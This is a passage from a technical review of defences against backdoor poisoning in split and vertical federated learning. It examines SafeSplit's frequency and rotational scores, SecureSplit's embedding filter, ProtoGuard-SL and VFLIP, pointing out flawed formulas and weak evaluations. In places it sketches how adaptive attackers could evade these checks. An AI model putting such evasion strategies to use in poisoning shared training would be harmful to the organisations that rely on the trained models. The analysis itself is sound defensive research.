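$$\frac{m_n}{m_n + \hat m_n} = \frac{M}{M + \hat M},$$

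so every client must have the same proportion of clean samples. It concludes that replacing the poison multiplies the squared difference between client gradients by

$$\frac{q^2 M^2}{(M + \hat M)^2},$$

where $q$ is the share of clients that are malicious.

The condition conflicts with the attacks in the experiments, because the proportion of clean samples differs between clients whenever some are honest and others send poison. For example, if ten clients have 100 samples each and two of them poison everything, 80% of all samples are clean. The theorem then requires 80% at every client, but eight clients have 100% and two have none.

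The condition does hold when no clients are malicious, but the formula then gives the wrong answer. In that case $q = 0$, and the theorem implies that the variance disappears. But HealSplit would have no poison to replace, and honest clients with different data would still produce different gradients.

The theorem closely resembles one for ordinary federated learning in *FedImpro* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). There, each client trains the upper layers on its own activations and on extra ones drawn from a distribution that all clients share. With $N$ private and $\hat N$ shared samples in total, the variance in the upper layers falls by a factor of $N^2/(N+\hat N)^2$. Both theorems require equal proportions at every client. The designer can meet this condition in FedImpro by choosing how many shared samples each client uses, but in HealSplit the attackers decide how much poison there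 is and where it goes. The earlier theorem also has no equivalent of the factor $q^2$.

Even a corrected version of Theorem 1 would not cover detection. The theorem assumes that the server has already replaced the poison with reliable activations from the global distribution, so it does not bound how much poison the graph misses or how many honest samples it marks as poisoned.

Good substitutes may also be hard to make. Tang and colleagues expected their method to reduce variance most with an early cut, but cutting ResNet-18 at the fifth layer gave 87.64% accuracy, compared with 88.45% at the ninth. They suspect that early activations are harder to imitate because they are larger and more detailed. HealSplit's generator may have the same difficulty with an early cut, which Khan and colleagues recommended to limit what an attacker can alter.

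## SafeSplit: reading the changes in the server's own layers

In U-shaped split learning where clients train one after another, the server doesn't have the labels that HealSplit needs. It also doesn't have updates that start from a shared model, which the older aggregation rules need. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) believe *SafeSplit* is the first defence against backdoors planted by clients in this arrangement. The server measures how each client's training changes the middle layers, which it runs itself.

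In SafeSplit's main experiment, the server holds 11,166,976 of the 11,181,642 parameters of a ResNet-18, about 99.9%, and computes every change to them. It therefore sees nearly all of the update by parameter count, but it still lacks the labels, the loss, and a fair basis for comparing one client's changes with another's.

The attacker controls at most $N/2 - 1$ of the $N$ clients. It controls everything those clients do, including how they compute the loss, and it knows which defence the server uses.

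### Obstacles under sequential training

One of the three obstacles Rieger and colleagues name is the server's lack of data. It can't look for poisoned training examples, and in their setting it has no validation data, so it can't compute a reference update as FLTrust does.

Another is that updates are not comparable, because each client starts from its predecessor's model. Suppose three honest clients in a row train the two-parameter network used earlier, in which the server predicts $bz$ from $z = ax$. Each holds the same example, $x = 1$ with $y = 2$, and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1. If both parameters start at 1, the clients change $b$ by 0.100, 0.087 and 0.070. These changes differ only because the model improves with each step. In a deep network, the starting point can also alter the direction of the change.

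The remaining obstacle is that one client's poisoning carries over to the clients that train after it. A server in federated learning can wait until every client has finished and then drop the suspicious updates. If the third of ten clients poisons a sequentially trained model, the next seven build on it, and a server that detects the attack at the end of the round must discard the work of eight clients. Repeating the round may not help, since an attacker can behave well the first time and attack during the repeat. A filter that always excludes somebody would also make the server repeat the round indefinitely.

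To deal with contamination, SafeSplit checks after every client and skips a suspicious state instead of retraining. It addresses the comparison problem less directly, by comparing changes from different starting points on the assumption that honest changes still resemble one another more than they resemble changes that insert a backdoor.

### Why a backdoor might show in low frequencies

The first of SafeSplit's two scores builds on a defence for ordinary federated learning, which Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023), in *FreqFed*, designed. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a grid of numbers as a mixture of wave patterns. For a change $D$ in a weight matrix with $M$ rows and $P$ columns, the coefficient for $k$ half-waves down the rows and $l$ across the columns is, up to scaling,

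$$X(k,l) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{P-1} D(m,n)\cos\left(\frac{k\pi(2m+1)}{2M}\right)\cos\left(\frac{l\pi(2n+1)}{2P}\right).$$

Small values of $k$ and $l$ correspond to low frequencies, which capture broad trends across the matrix. For a square matrix, Fereidooni and colleagues keep the coefficients where $k + l$ is at most half the side length, roughly an eighth of the total. Rieger and colleagues don't give their own cut-off.

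SafeSplit looks at low frequencies because they account for most of the change early in training, while the high ones follow as the model converges. A backdoor forces a partly trained model to learn something that contradicts what honest clients have taught it, for example that a car in front of a striped wall is a bird. The attacker's training should therefore produce large low-frequency changes again, as in early training. Honest clients with similar data should change the model in similar ways, and Rieger and colleagues expect those with different data to change it in unrelated directions rather than opposing ones.

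The weak point is the meaning of "frequency". Fereidooni and colleagues describe a progression from low to high frequency in the functions that networks learn to approximate, whereas SafeSplit applies it to the grid of weights. For example, the four neighbouring weight changes $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ form a slow wave. Reordering the hidden units they belong to can turn them into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, a fast wave, and if the adjoining layers are reordered to match, the network still computes the same function. Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, a theory about smooth and wiggly functions doesn't by itself carry over to weight matrices.

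All clients inherit the same order, so the comparison between them is consistent. But the low frequencies are then a fixed set of directions in which to measure changes, and whether backdoors concentrate there must be tested by experiment. With the usual scaling, the complete DCT preserves Euclidean distances, so the score differs from a distance between raw changes only because it discards the high frequencies. SafeSplit's pseudocode does not discard them, though the text and the formula do.

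### Scoring and rolling back

SafeSplit works as follows after each client's turn:

1. The server stores the new state of its layers, $B_t$, and keeps the last $N$ states.
2. It computes the low-frequency part of each change, $S_t = \mathrm{DCT}_{\text{low}}(B_t - B_{t-1})$.
3. It gives each state a frequency score, the sum of the Euclidean distances from its $S_t$ to the $N/2 + 1$ closest others.
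4. It gives each state a second, rotational score, meant to capture changes in direction.
5. It accepts the states that are among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest on both scores.
6. The next client starts from the most recent accepted state.

A state consists of the server's layers and the clients' matching first and last layers. Each client signs its own layers and passes them on with those of earlier clients. The server tells the next client which set to use, but never receives the clients' layers.

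The frequency score is similar to Krum's, and both count only near neighbours to guard against extreme models. With $N/2 - 1$ attackers, each honest state has only $N/2$ other honest states to compare with, so a sum of distances to $N/2 + 1$ others must include at least one attacker's. The pseudocode avoids this by counting each state's zero distance to itself as one of the $N/2 + 1$.

Rieger and colleagues' slides show the simplest rollback, in which the third client's state fails, the second's passes, and the fourth client trains from the second's state. An invented example with four clients shows more of what can happen. The server part is a single number that starts at 0, client D is malicious, and the frequency score is calculated as in the pseudocode. Three of the four states pass each test.

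| Client | Change | State afterwards | Frequency score | Rotational score (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Accepted |
| B | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| C | +0.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Fails on rotation |
| D, malicious | −3.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.6 | Fails on frequency |

D's state is the newest, but both it and C's state fail, so the server goes back to B's state, 2.2. Client A starts its second turn from there. Going back removes the attack but also discards C's honest work.

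The server always has a state to return to, because two lists of $N/2 + 1$ states out of $N$ must share at least two. But because each test accepts states by rank, $N/2 - 1$ states fail it whether or not anyone is attacking. With ten clients, that is four states per test. If all ten clients were honest and the ranking were pure chance, the newest state would fail at least one test 40% of the time if the two tests always agreed, and 64% of the time if they were independent. With two attackers among the ten, each test would still reject at least two honest states. Rieger and colleagues describe the exclusion of honest clients as occasional, which is hard to reconcile with their rule.

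The example also shows a problem with the formula for $S_t$. Suppose A's second turn again adds 1.0, which takes the server part from 2.2 to 3.2. The previous stored state is D's, at 0.1, so $B_t - B_{t-1}$ gives 3.1 instead of 1.0. The formula adds the reversal of D's attack to A's honest change. A still passes here because D's change remains the most extreme, but in a larger group this error could make an honest client fail if it follows an attacker. The formula should subtract the state the client started from. The implementation may do so, but the published pseudocode does not.

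A missed attack is harder to undo because both scores measure only what each client changed. If D had passed, A would have trained on a poisoned state, and A's own change could have looked normal. A later rollback to A's state would keep the backdoor.

### What the rotational score measures

Rieger and colleagues intend the second score to follow the direction and trajectory of training, where the first measures size and difference. They define an angle $\theta(t)$ for each state, take its rate of change, and divide by a full turn:

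$$\omega(t) = \frac{\theta(t) - \theta(t-1)}{\Delta t}, \qquad R_D = \frac{\omega(t)}{2\pi}.$$

The time step $\Delta t$ is 1. The score of a state is the sum of the absolute differences between its $R_D$ and those of other states. Both $R_D$ and the score depend on $\theta$, which has three definitions.

The version that Rieger and colleagues published at the NDSS security conference uses the angle between successive states,

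$$\theta(t) = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}\right).$$

This is a real angle, though it gives only the amount of turning. Turning five degrees one way or the other yields the same value. In a corrected version, Rieger and colleagues explain that they wrote arccos by accident and replace the formula with

$$\theta(t) = \arctan(B_t),$$

applied to each weight separately. Weights in a neural network are usually small, and the arctangent of a small number is almost the number itself. If a weight goes from 0.05 to 0.06, its "angle" changes by 0.00997. If it goes to 0.07, the angle changes by 0.01993. So this version measures ordinary change in the weights, divided by $2\pi$. Doubling a client's change roughly doubles its $R_D$, which contradicts the claim that the score is robust to scale.

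An appendix to the corrected version gives a more elaborate definition, and the slides describe the same steps. The server arranges the weights in a matrix and computes the mean $r_i$ of each row and $c_j$ of each column. It then gives each weight $W_{ij}$ the coordinates $(W_{ij} r_i, W_{ij} c_j)$, and $\theta$ is the angle of that point. The weight cancels in the ratio of the coordinates, so $\theta$ depends only on the ratio of $r_i$ to $c_j$ and on the signs of the coordinates.

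This is an odd quantity to track because it doesn't reliably reflect how much the weights change. When both means are 0.001 and the weight is positive, the angle is 45 degrees. If the row mean falls to −0.001, the angle moves by 90 degrees. The means of trained weights are often near zero, so tiny shifts can produce large rotations. Large changes can also leave the angles the same. For example, adding some amount to two diagonally opposite weights in a two-by-two block and subtracting it from the other two preserves every row and column mean, so no angle changes as long as every weight keeps its sign.

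The slides and the appendix both use this third definition, which suggests that it is the one Rieger and colleagues ran. The results tables are the same in both versions of the paper, which is consistent with an error only in the formula. A score can separate attackers from honest clients even if it doesn't measure what its designers say it does, but the formulas give little reason to call this one the direction of training, because none of them uses anything about the path between the start and end of a client's turn.

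Rieger and colleagues plot the two scores over 500 training steps and report a clear gap between malicious and honest states. They argue that each score can detect what the other misses. The gap narrows as the model converges, so they recommend stopping training at that point. They report no attack success rates with only one score in use, so the contribution of the rotational score is unknown.

### Results with ten clients

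The standard test has ten clients, two of them malicious. The backdoor for CIFAR-10 makes the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On the other datasets the trigger is a coloured rectangle, which Rieger and colleagues also tried on CIFAR-10. Besides the datasets already described, they used CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of small pictures, and GTSRB, with 43 kinds of German traffic sign. All figures are percentages measured with the attack running.

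| Data and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
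| GTSRB, rectangle | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

SafeSplit also reduced the striped-background attack's success rate to zero on three other networks, with 5 to 20 clients, and with up to 40% of clients malicious, the most its assumptions allow with ten clients. Moving the cuts in ResNet-18 did not change this result. When two clients tried to make the model swap two classes, SafeSplit lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 3.8%, close to the 3.4% that a clean model produces through ordinary mistakes.

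Allowing for rounding, each undefended success rate for the striped-background attack is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests a test set of about 150 images. The zeros reported with SafeSplit would then still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, if the trials were independent. In a separate check, a clean CIFAR-10 model classified 10.5% of images with the rectangle as birds, the attacker's target, because the rectangle hides part of the picture. SafeSplit's rate of 0.3% is far below that. The clean and defended models presumably came from different runs or settings, and the comparison shows how much this baseline can vary.

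SafeSplit reduced accuracy slightly on most datasets and more on others. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and no attack, accuracy after 50 rounds of training was 69.3% without SafeSplit and 66.6% with it, a drop that Rieger and colleagues don't consider significant. The drop probably occurred because the acceptance rule skipped some honest clients' work. The largest loss under attack was with VGG11, where accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.0%.

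Rieger and colleagues compared SafeSplit with three defences adapted from federated learning. Krum used the distances between changes in the server's part of the model. FreqFed, which normally groups updates by their low frequencies and averages the largest group, was given SafeSplit's rollback structure. Differential privacy limited the size of changes and added random noise. On CIFAR-10, with a moderate difference between the clients' data, only SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate to zero, and differential privacy was the only defence that noticeably harmed accuracy. These results appear in a chart without exact figures.

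All the methods had access to the same server layers, and SafeSplit stopped this attack, so those layers contained enough information to do so. The adapted rules therefore can't have failed because of missing parameters alone. Krum may have failed partly because it selects the most central state, which can be an old one, while sequential training needs the latest good state. FreqFed is more informative because it already had both the low frequencies and the rollback. Its failure must come from the remaining differences, which include the clustering and the absence of a second score, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Dou and colleagues compare their own filter for feature-split learning with seven defences, but SafeSplit is not one of them.

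Each check's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of clients, from 5 up to 30, and reached tens of seconds in Python code without parallel processing. Because the server runs a check after every client, the total time per round grows with the square of the number of clients. Storage also grows, and ten copies of the ResNet-18 server part take about 450 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Rieger and colleagues mention language models as a possible use. Thirty copies of a server part with seven billion parameters would need 420 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, unless training changed only a small set of added parameters.

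### Attackers who adjust to the scores

The most obvious way for an attacker to avoid detection is to poison less data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time when 25% of the malicious clients' data was poisoned, 88.7% at 50%, and 59.3% at 75%, the level used in the main test. SafeSplit stopped the attack at all three levels, so its success in the main test did not depend on the attack there being weaker.

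Rieger and colleagues then gave attackers a loss function that rewards evasion,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{ano}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards learning the poisoned task and $L_{\text{ano}}$ penalises a high anomaly score. They tried penalties based on the rotational score, the frequency score, both together, and plain Euclidean distance. For reference, the attackers compared their model with the server part as it stood before their turn or with one that had been through honest training. The backdoor never survived. With the frequency penalty, the attack was either detectable, too weak to plant anything, or so compromised between the two aims that the model behaved unnaturally and failed the other test.

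The test assumes the attacker knows the server part, which is more than a client should know, so in this respect the test favours the attacker. But it is unclear how a client would apply such a penalty. A client influences the server part only through its smashed data and the gradient it returns for the server's output. A penalty on the server's parameters doesn't pass through that output, so an ordinary client can't add it to the gradient. The undefended attack had a success rate of 51.3% when the rotational penalty made up a quarter of the loss and 62.0% when it made up three quarters, which raises doubts about how much the penalty constrained anything.

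A more realistic adaptive attacker would keep a copy of the server part, as Rieger and colleagues suggest it could, and search for smashed data and gradients that plant the backdoor through inconspicuous changes. It could also wait until the model has nearly converged, when the gap between honest and malicious scores is smallest. Rieger and colleagues tested neither strategy.

### Unusual clients and a dependable majority

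SafeSplit never bans a client, so one skipped by mistake can contribute in the next round. This helps when mistakes are random. But if a client's data is consistently unusual, as at the rare-disease hospital, the server may skip that client every round, which has the same effect as a ban.

The experiments give limited information about such clients. Rieger and colleagues assigned each client a main class and varied the share of its data drawn from all classes, from 100% down to 60%. SafeSplit kept the attack success rate at zero throughout, but accuracy was 1.3 to 3.9 points lower than in the undefended model under attack. Even at 60%, every client has a good deal of ordinary data, so none is as unusual as that hospital.

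SafeSplit's assumption of an honest majority is also demanding. Rieger and colleagues describe clients as mostly anonymous mobile devices, and an attacker who can register many such devices may be able to gain a majority. If malicious changes fill more than half of the stored states, honest changes become the outliers.

### Poison in the client's own layers

By examining its own layers, the server can't detect a change that a client makes only to the client's layers. To test whether such a change could plant a backdoor, Rieger and colleagues had malicious clients alternate clean batches, which trained the whole network, with poisoned batches, which trained only the last layers and sent no gradients back to the server. The backdoor failed even without a defence, and they conclude that an attacker has to change the server's layers.

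That conclusion may hold only for small client parts. In their ResNet-18, the client's last part is a single layer with 5,130 parameters. It can only recombine the features it receives, so it can barely respond to striped backgrounds if those features don't distinguish them. In their VGG11, the last part has 4.2 million parameters, 31% of the network. They don't say which network they used for this test, and the attackers left the first layers clean. Poisoned first layers might learn to turn a trigger into something the server part already recognises as a bird.

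An attacker can also replace its layers after training, just before it passes them on. In the earlier example where the attacker handed over a damaged $a$, the next honest client changes $b$ by about 0.073, compared with 0.087 without the attack. That client's loss more than triples, but in U-shaped training the server doesn't see the loss, and the change in $b$ reveals little about the attack.

If the damage is larger, the server may reject the wrong client. It accepts the attacker's state because the change to the server's layers was normal. The next client is honest but starts from damaged layers, so it produces an unusual change and the server rejects it. The server then rolls back to the latest accepted state, which is the attacker's, and sends the same damaged layers to the following client. This follows from the published procedure, not from an experiment, and a client that notices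 its high loss could report it outside the protocol. Sheybani and colleagues, four of whom also worked on SafeSplit, later moved the frequency check to the clients, which hold the layers that the server can't inspect.

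## SecureSplit and prototype checks: filtering embeddings in feature-split learning

In feature-split learning, where clients hold different features of the same examples, the server has the labels and the loss that SafeSplit's server lacks. But every client contributes to every example, so the server can't sort clients by the examples they bring. SecureSplit (Dou and colleagues) and *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) filter examples instead. In both methods, the server joins all the clients' embeddings of an example into one vector and leaves the example out of training if the vector looks wrong.

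### Why the server filters examples

Removing a suspect client is rarely practical in feature-split learning. According to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, the model needs every client's embedding to make a prediction, so expelling one client typically means rebuilding the system from scratch.

The setting also prevents the attacker from changing labels. Cho and colleagues explain that attackers therefore add their trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class. They first have to identify these examples, often from a few known labels. Once the model is in use, they add the trigger to examples of other classes. Because the label on a poisoned example is usually correct, checking labels won't expose the poisoning. The poisoned examples are also concentrated in the target class. With ten equal classes, poisoning 1% of all examples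 means poisoning 10% of that class.

When a filter on joined vectors drops an example, it discards every client's contribution to that example, including those from honest clients. A malicious client could therefore get an honest example excluded by sending an unusual embedding for it.

### SecureSplit step by step

In each training round, the server takes the joined embeddings of $m$ examples and does the following:

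1. It compresses them with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then lays the points out in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay close. The default is two dimensions.
2. It expands the result with a polynomial kernel transformation, which replaces the coordinates with products of them. A degree-two version turns $(u_1, u_2)$ into $(u_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,u_1u_2, u_2^2)$.
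3. It computes the coordinate-wise median $\Lambda$ of all the expanded points $\bar E_k$.
4. It finds the smallest radius $R$ at which a ball around $\Lambda$ holds at least half of the points.
5. It enlarges the ball according to the variance $\sigma$ of the points and keeps the examples inside:

$$R_{\text{adp}} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right) R, \qquad \text{keep } k \text{ if } \lVert \bar E_k - \Lambda \rVert \le R_{\text{adp}}.$$

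With the default $\alpha = 1.5$, the radius grows by at most two thirds. The idea is that poison increases the variance, so the radius should be smaller when the variance is high.

The expansion computes everything from the compressed coordinates, so it can't restore information lost in the compression, although Dou and colleagues say it restores lost variation. It can change which points look distant. For example, squaring the evenly spaced points 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, which are unevenly spaced. The effect depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary in a UMAP layout. If the same three points are shifted to −1, 0 and 1, their squares are 1, 0 and 1, so the two ends coincide unless the expansion also keeps lower powers. Dou and colleagues give neither the polynomial's degree nor a rule for placing the origin.

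In an invented example of the ball, six points lie on a line after the expansion. A to E are clean and F is poisoned. The median is 4, and the smallest ball containing at least three points has radius 2. The variance is 13.1, so the enlarged radius is only 2.14.

| Example | Position | Distance from median | Inside the enlarged ball | Inside if all positions are divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
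| A, clean | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| B, clean | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| C, clean | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| D, clean | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| E, clean | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| F, poisoned | 12 | 8 | No | No |

The filter removes both the poison and A. If every position is divided by ten, the relative arrangement of the points stays the same, but the filter keeps A because the variance falls to 0.13, the multiplier rises from 1.07 to 1.61, and the new radius of 0.32 includes A at 0.3. The filter's strictness therefore depends partly on the scale of the coordinates, unless an implementation standardises them first.

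### Old rules applied to embeddings

Dou and colleagues used four clients, one of which was malicious and poisoned 1% of the training embeddings, starting in round 80 of 120. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, CINIC-10 (an extension of CIFAR-10) and ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They took four of their five attacks from earlier work and designed the fifth against SecureSplit.

Three of the baselines, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and HDBSCAN, were adapted from methods that researchers also use on model updates. Multi-Krum kept the several joined embeddings closest to their neighbours, whereas Krum would keep only one. HDBSCAN grouped the embeddings into dense clusters. Among the other baselines, differential privacy added random noise to the embeddings, and the two pruning methods removed weights from the server's part of the model. VFLIP, from Cho and colleagues, checks each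 client's embedding against the others.

The averages below, in per cent, are calculated from the published results for the 20 combinations of dataset and attack.

| Defence | Mean attack success | Range of attack success | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 43–94 | 78 |
| Trimmed mean | 57 | 40–90 | 72 |
| Multi-Krum | 49 | 33–65 | 67 |
| HDBSCAN | 65 | 42–94 | 76 |
| Differential privacy | 57 | 35–94 | 77 |
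| Model pruning | 59 | 39–81 | 76 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 47 | 17–68 | 75 |
| VFLIP | 14 | 7–32 | 73 |
| SecureSplit | 5 | 2–9 | 81 |

Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum therefore work poorly on embeddings. With either rule, the backdoor still works about half the time, and accuracy falls by 6 points with trimmed mean and 11 with Multi-Krum. Dou and colleagues don't report how many values or embeddings each rule removed, so better settings might have improved these results.

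Hu, Chen and Wang, who propose another defence in *FILTER*, say feature-split learning is hard to defend particularly because the server doesn't control the entire model. This lack of control can't explain the differences in the table, since SecureSplit and the adapted rules received the same embeddings. Complete updates wouldn't fix Krum here either, because the clients' networks have no common coordinates.

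The way SecureSplit represents the embeddings matters more. When Dou and colleagues applied its ball to the raw embeddings on CIFAR-10, it did as badly as the old rules, with attack success of 45% to 67% at the first radius and 57% to 70% at the enlarged one. After the compression and expansion, attack success was 17% to 22% with K-means, a standard clustering method, and 1% to 4% with the ball at its first radius. Accuracy with that smaller ball was 3 to 6 points lower than with the full method, so the enlargement improves accuracy but makes the defence slightly less secure.

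Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler compression method that keeps the directions of greatest variation, did about as well as UMAP against three of the five attacks. Against the other two, attack success rose to 22% and 25% with PCA.

In a test with eight clients, three of them malicious, attacks succeeded 4% to 14% of the time against SecureSplit and 21% to 39% against VFLIP. SecureSplit's central assumption concerns the number of poisoned examples, so it still holds with more malicious clients if they all poison the same few examples.

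Dou and colleagues' published description of their set-up probably leaves something out. They describe the client parts for CIFAR-10 as four-layer fully connected networks, which are poorly suited to images, yet their undefended model reached 80% to 84% accuracy under attack. Cho and colleagues reached 75% to 77% with the same number of clients and VGG19, a much stronger image network.

### SecureSplit against SafeSplit

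SecureSplit's filter doesn't use labels, so it can also run in U-shaped split learning. Dou and colleagues tested it there with SafeSplit's attack and ten-client setup, in which two clients are malicious, and filtered the smashed data before they entered the server part. Across four datasets, SecureSplit reduced attack success to 4–8%, compared with 15–32% for SafeSplit. Its accuracy was also 1 to 7 points higher.

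This is the only direct comparison between the two signals, and it is hard to interpret. For SafeSplit, Dou and colleagues found 23% on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10, whereas Rieger and colleagues had measured 0.0% and at most 0.3%. Dou and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report results for VFLIP, which needs several clients' embeddings of the same example. In U-shaped split learning, only one client holds each example, so VFLIP must have needed substantial changes that they don't describe.

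A clean majority is also less certain in that arrangement. Clients train in turn, and in SafeSplit's main test a malicious client poisoned 75% of its data. If the server filtered each client's smashed data separately, the median would fall among the poisoned examples, and the filter would tend to discard the clean ones. Pooling several clients' data would avoid this, but Dou and colleagues don't say whether they pooled it.

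### One median for all classes

SecureSplit computes one median over all classes, even though its server has the labels. Training a classifier moves the classes apart, so the median can fall in a region that belongs to none of them.

Suppose four clean classes of equal size lie close to −11, −1, 1 and 11 on a line. The median is about 0, and a ball of radius 1 holds half of the points. The variance is 61, so the enlarged radius is only 1.02, and the filter keeps the two middle classes and discards the outer two. The distance between the classes raises the variance, so the formula enlarges the ball less, just as it would if poison had raised the variance.

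The accuracies show that the filter did not remove whole classes in the experiments. A model with no training examples for one of ten equal classes could hardly exceed 90%, and SecureSplit reached 96% to 98% on MNIST. Perhaps the expansion moved the clean classes closer together relative to the poisoned embeddings. But Dou and colleagues don't report how many clean examples the filter dropped from each class, and the classes in all four datasets are similar in size. The filter could much more easily remove a rare class far from the median, with little effect on overall accuracy.

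### ProtoGuard-SL

ProtoGuard-SL uses the labels to avoid this problem. For each class $c$, the server computes a prototype $p_c$, the coordinate-wise median of that class's joined embeddings. It then describes each example by its similarity to every prototype,

$$v_k = \left[\cos(E_k, p_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(E_k, p_C)\right],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, and measures how far this description lies from the median description $\mu$ of the example's own class:

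$$s_k = \lVert v_k - \mu_{y_k} \rVert.$$

In an invented example, pictures of cats typically have a similarity of 0.9 to the cat prototype, 0.6 to the dog prototype and 0.1 to the lorry prototype. A cat picture with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 is still most similar to the cat prototype, but its unusual similarity to the lorry prototype gives it a score of 0.41. Unlike SecureSplit, the method compares each example with others of its class, so it doesn't penalise cats or lorries for being far apart.

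The filter ranks the scores within each class and computes

$$p_k = \frac{\left|\{s \in S_c : s \ge s_k\}\right| + 1}{|S_c| + 1},$$

where $S_c$ contains the scores for class $c$. It keeps an example if $p_k$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. This is a conformal p-value, a statistic that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For an ordinary clean example in a clean class, $\alpha$ is roughly the chance of rejection. The method does not bound the chance of missing poison.

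Shui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so in a class of 99 examples with distinct scores, the filter drops 49 even when no one is attacking. SecureSplit enlarges its ball to avoid discarding that much clean data.

The ProtoGuard-SL tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Bank Marketing (records of whether customers accepted an offer), with four clients, one of them malicious, and 5% of the data poisoned. Against three attacks, ProtoGuard-SL cut attack success from 89–95% to 3–8%, and accuracy was equal to or higher than without a defence. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose to 35–48% without the similarity descriptions and to 19–27% when the filter ignored classes.

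About 88% of customers in the full Bank Marketing dataset refused the offer, so unless Shui and colleagues rebalanced the data, a model that always predicted a refusal would beat their accuracy of 82% to 86%. They cite SecureSplit but don't compare their method with it.

### How much poison a class can hold

The CIFAR-10 results at different thresholds show how much ProtoGuard-SL relies on discarding data. The figures are percentages, and each range covers the three attacks.

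| Threshold $\alpha$ | Approximate share of each class dropped | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 46–69 | 74–82 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3–6 | 83–85 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 4–7 | 82–83 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 3–9 | 52–57 |

The concentration of poison in one class may explain why dropping 30% of the examples fails when only 5% are poisoned. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so if all the poison is in the target class, it makes up half of that class. A filter that drops 30% of the class leaves at least two fifths of the poison, while one that drops 50% can remove all of it, but only if every example it drops is poisoned.

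But at that level, the class has no clean majority for the median to reflect, and a slightly higher poisoning rate would give the attacker a majority. If the attackers instead spread their poison over all classes, the filter drops six times as many examples as are poisoned and still misses enough to leave the backdoor working, so its ranking is much weaker than the headline results suggest. Shui and colleagues don't say how they distributed the poison or how many poisoned examples the filter caught.

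SecureSplit's pooled median can tolerate a fully poisoned class as long as most examples overall are clean. When Dou and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10% on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed below 10%. If that poison was all in the target class, the entire class was poisoned, and a perfect filter would have left no examples of it to train on. The poisoning started only after 80 rounds, which would have helped because the model could learn the class first.

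Dou and colleagues justify assuming a clean majority by arguing that an attacker who poisoned most of the data would be easy to detect. This is an assumption about the attacker's behaviour, as the protocol does not limit the poisoned share: a malicious client sends an embedding for every example. VFLIP instead relies on most clients being honest, and Cho and colleagues report that its results stayed stable when they raised the attackers' poisoning budget from 10% to 90%.

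### VFLIP in other researchers' hands

VFLIP relies on attackers being unable to change labels. During training, the trigger appears only alongside the other clients' embeddings of target-class examples. When an attacker later adds it to an example from another class, the combination is new, so VFLIP predicts the malicious embedding poorly from the honest ones. With four clients, VFLIP removes an embedding only if the predictions from all three others are poor. It then reconstructs all four embeddings from those that remain and passes the reconstructions to the server's part of the model.

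VFLIP's reported performance varies greatly. In tests of the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10, with four clients and one attacker, Cho and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 3% under VFLIP, Dou and colleagues 17%, and Shui and colleagues 35%. The networks and trigger strengths differed, and the last two groups were comparing VFLIP with their own competing methods.

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* provides a more independent test, though it does not include SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL. Its benchmark, BVBench, runs nine attacks and eight defences under common settings, on five datasets whose features divide naturally between organisations. VFLIP, one of the defences, reduced attack success on all five datasets but left the model nearly useless. On a dataset of sensor readings, the model's score on clean examples, averaged so that rare classes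 count as much as common ones, fell from 62.81 to 0.31.

On a two-class version of NUS-WIDE, VFLIP lowered attack success from 82.80% to exactly 50.00%, averaged over both target classes. The score was 41.94 both with and without the trigger. A model that predicted the same class for every input would produce this pattern, so the lower attack success is not evidence of protection.

The collapse may be due more to the configuration than to the idea. For datasets the original work didn't cover, the benchmark reused settings from CIFAR-10. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, lost only 2 to 3 points of accuracy on average with four clients. Still, a defence that needs careful tuning for each dataset is hard to use against an unknown attack. Another defence, from *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), preserved more accuracy in the benchmark but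 barely reduced attack success on four of the five datasets.

### Poison that stays close to normal

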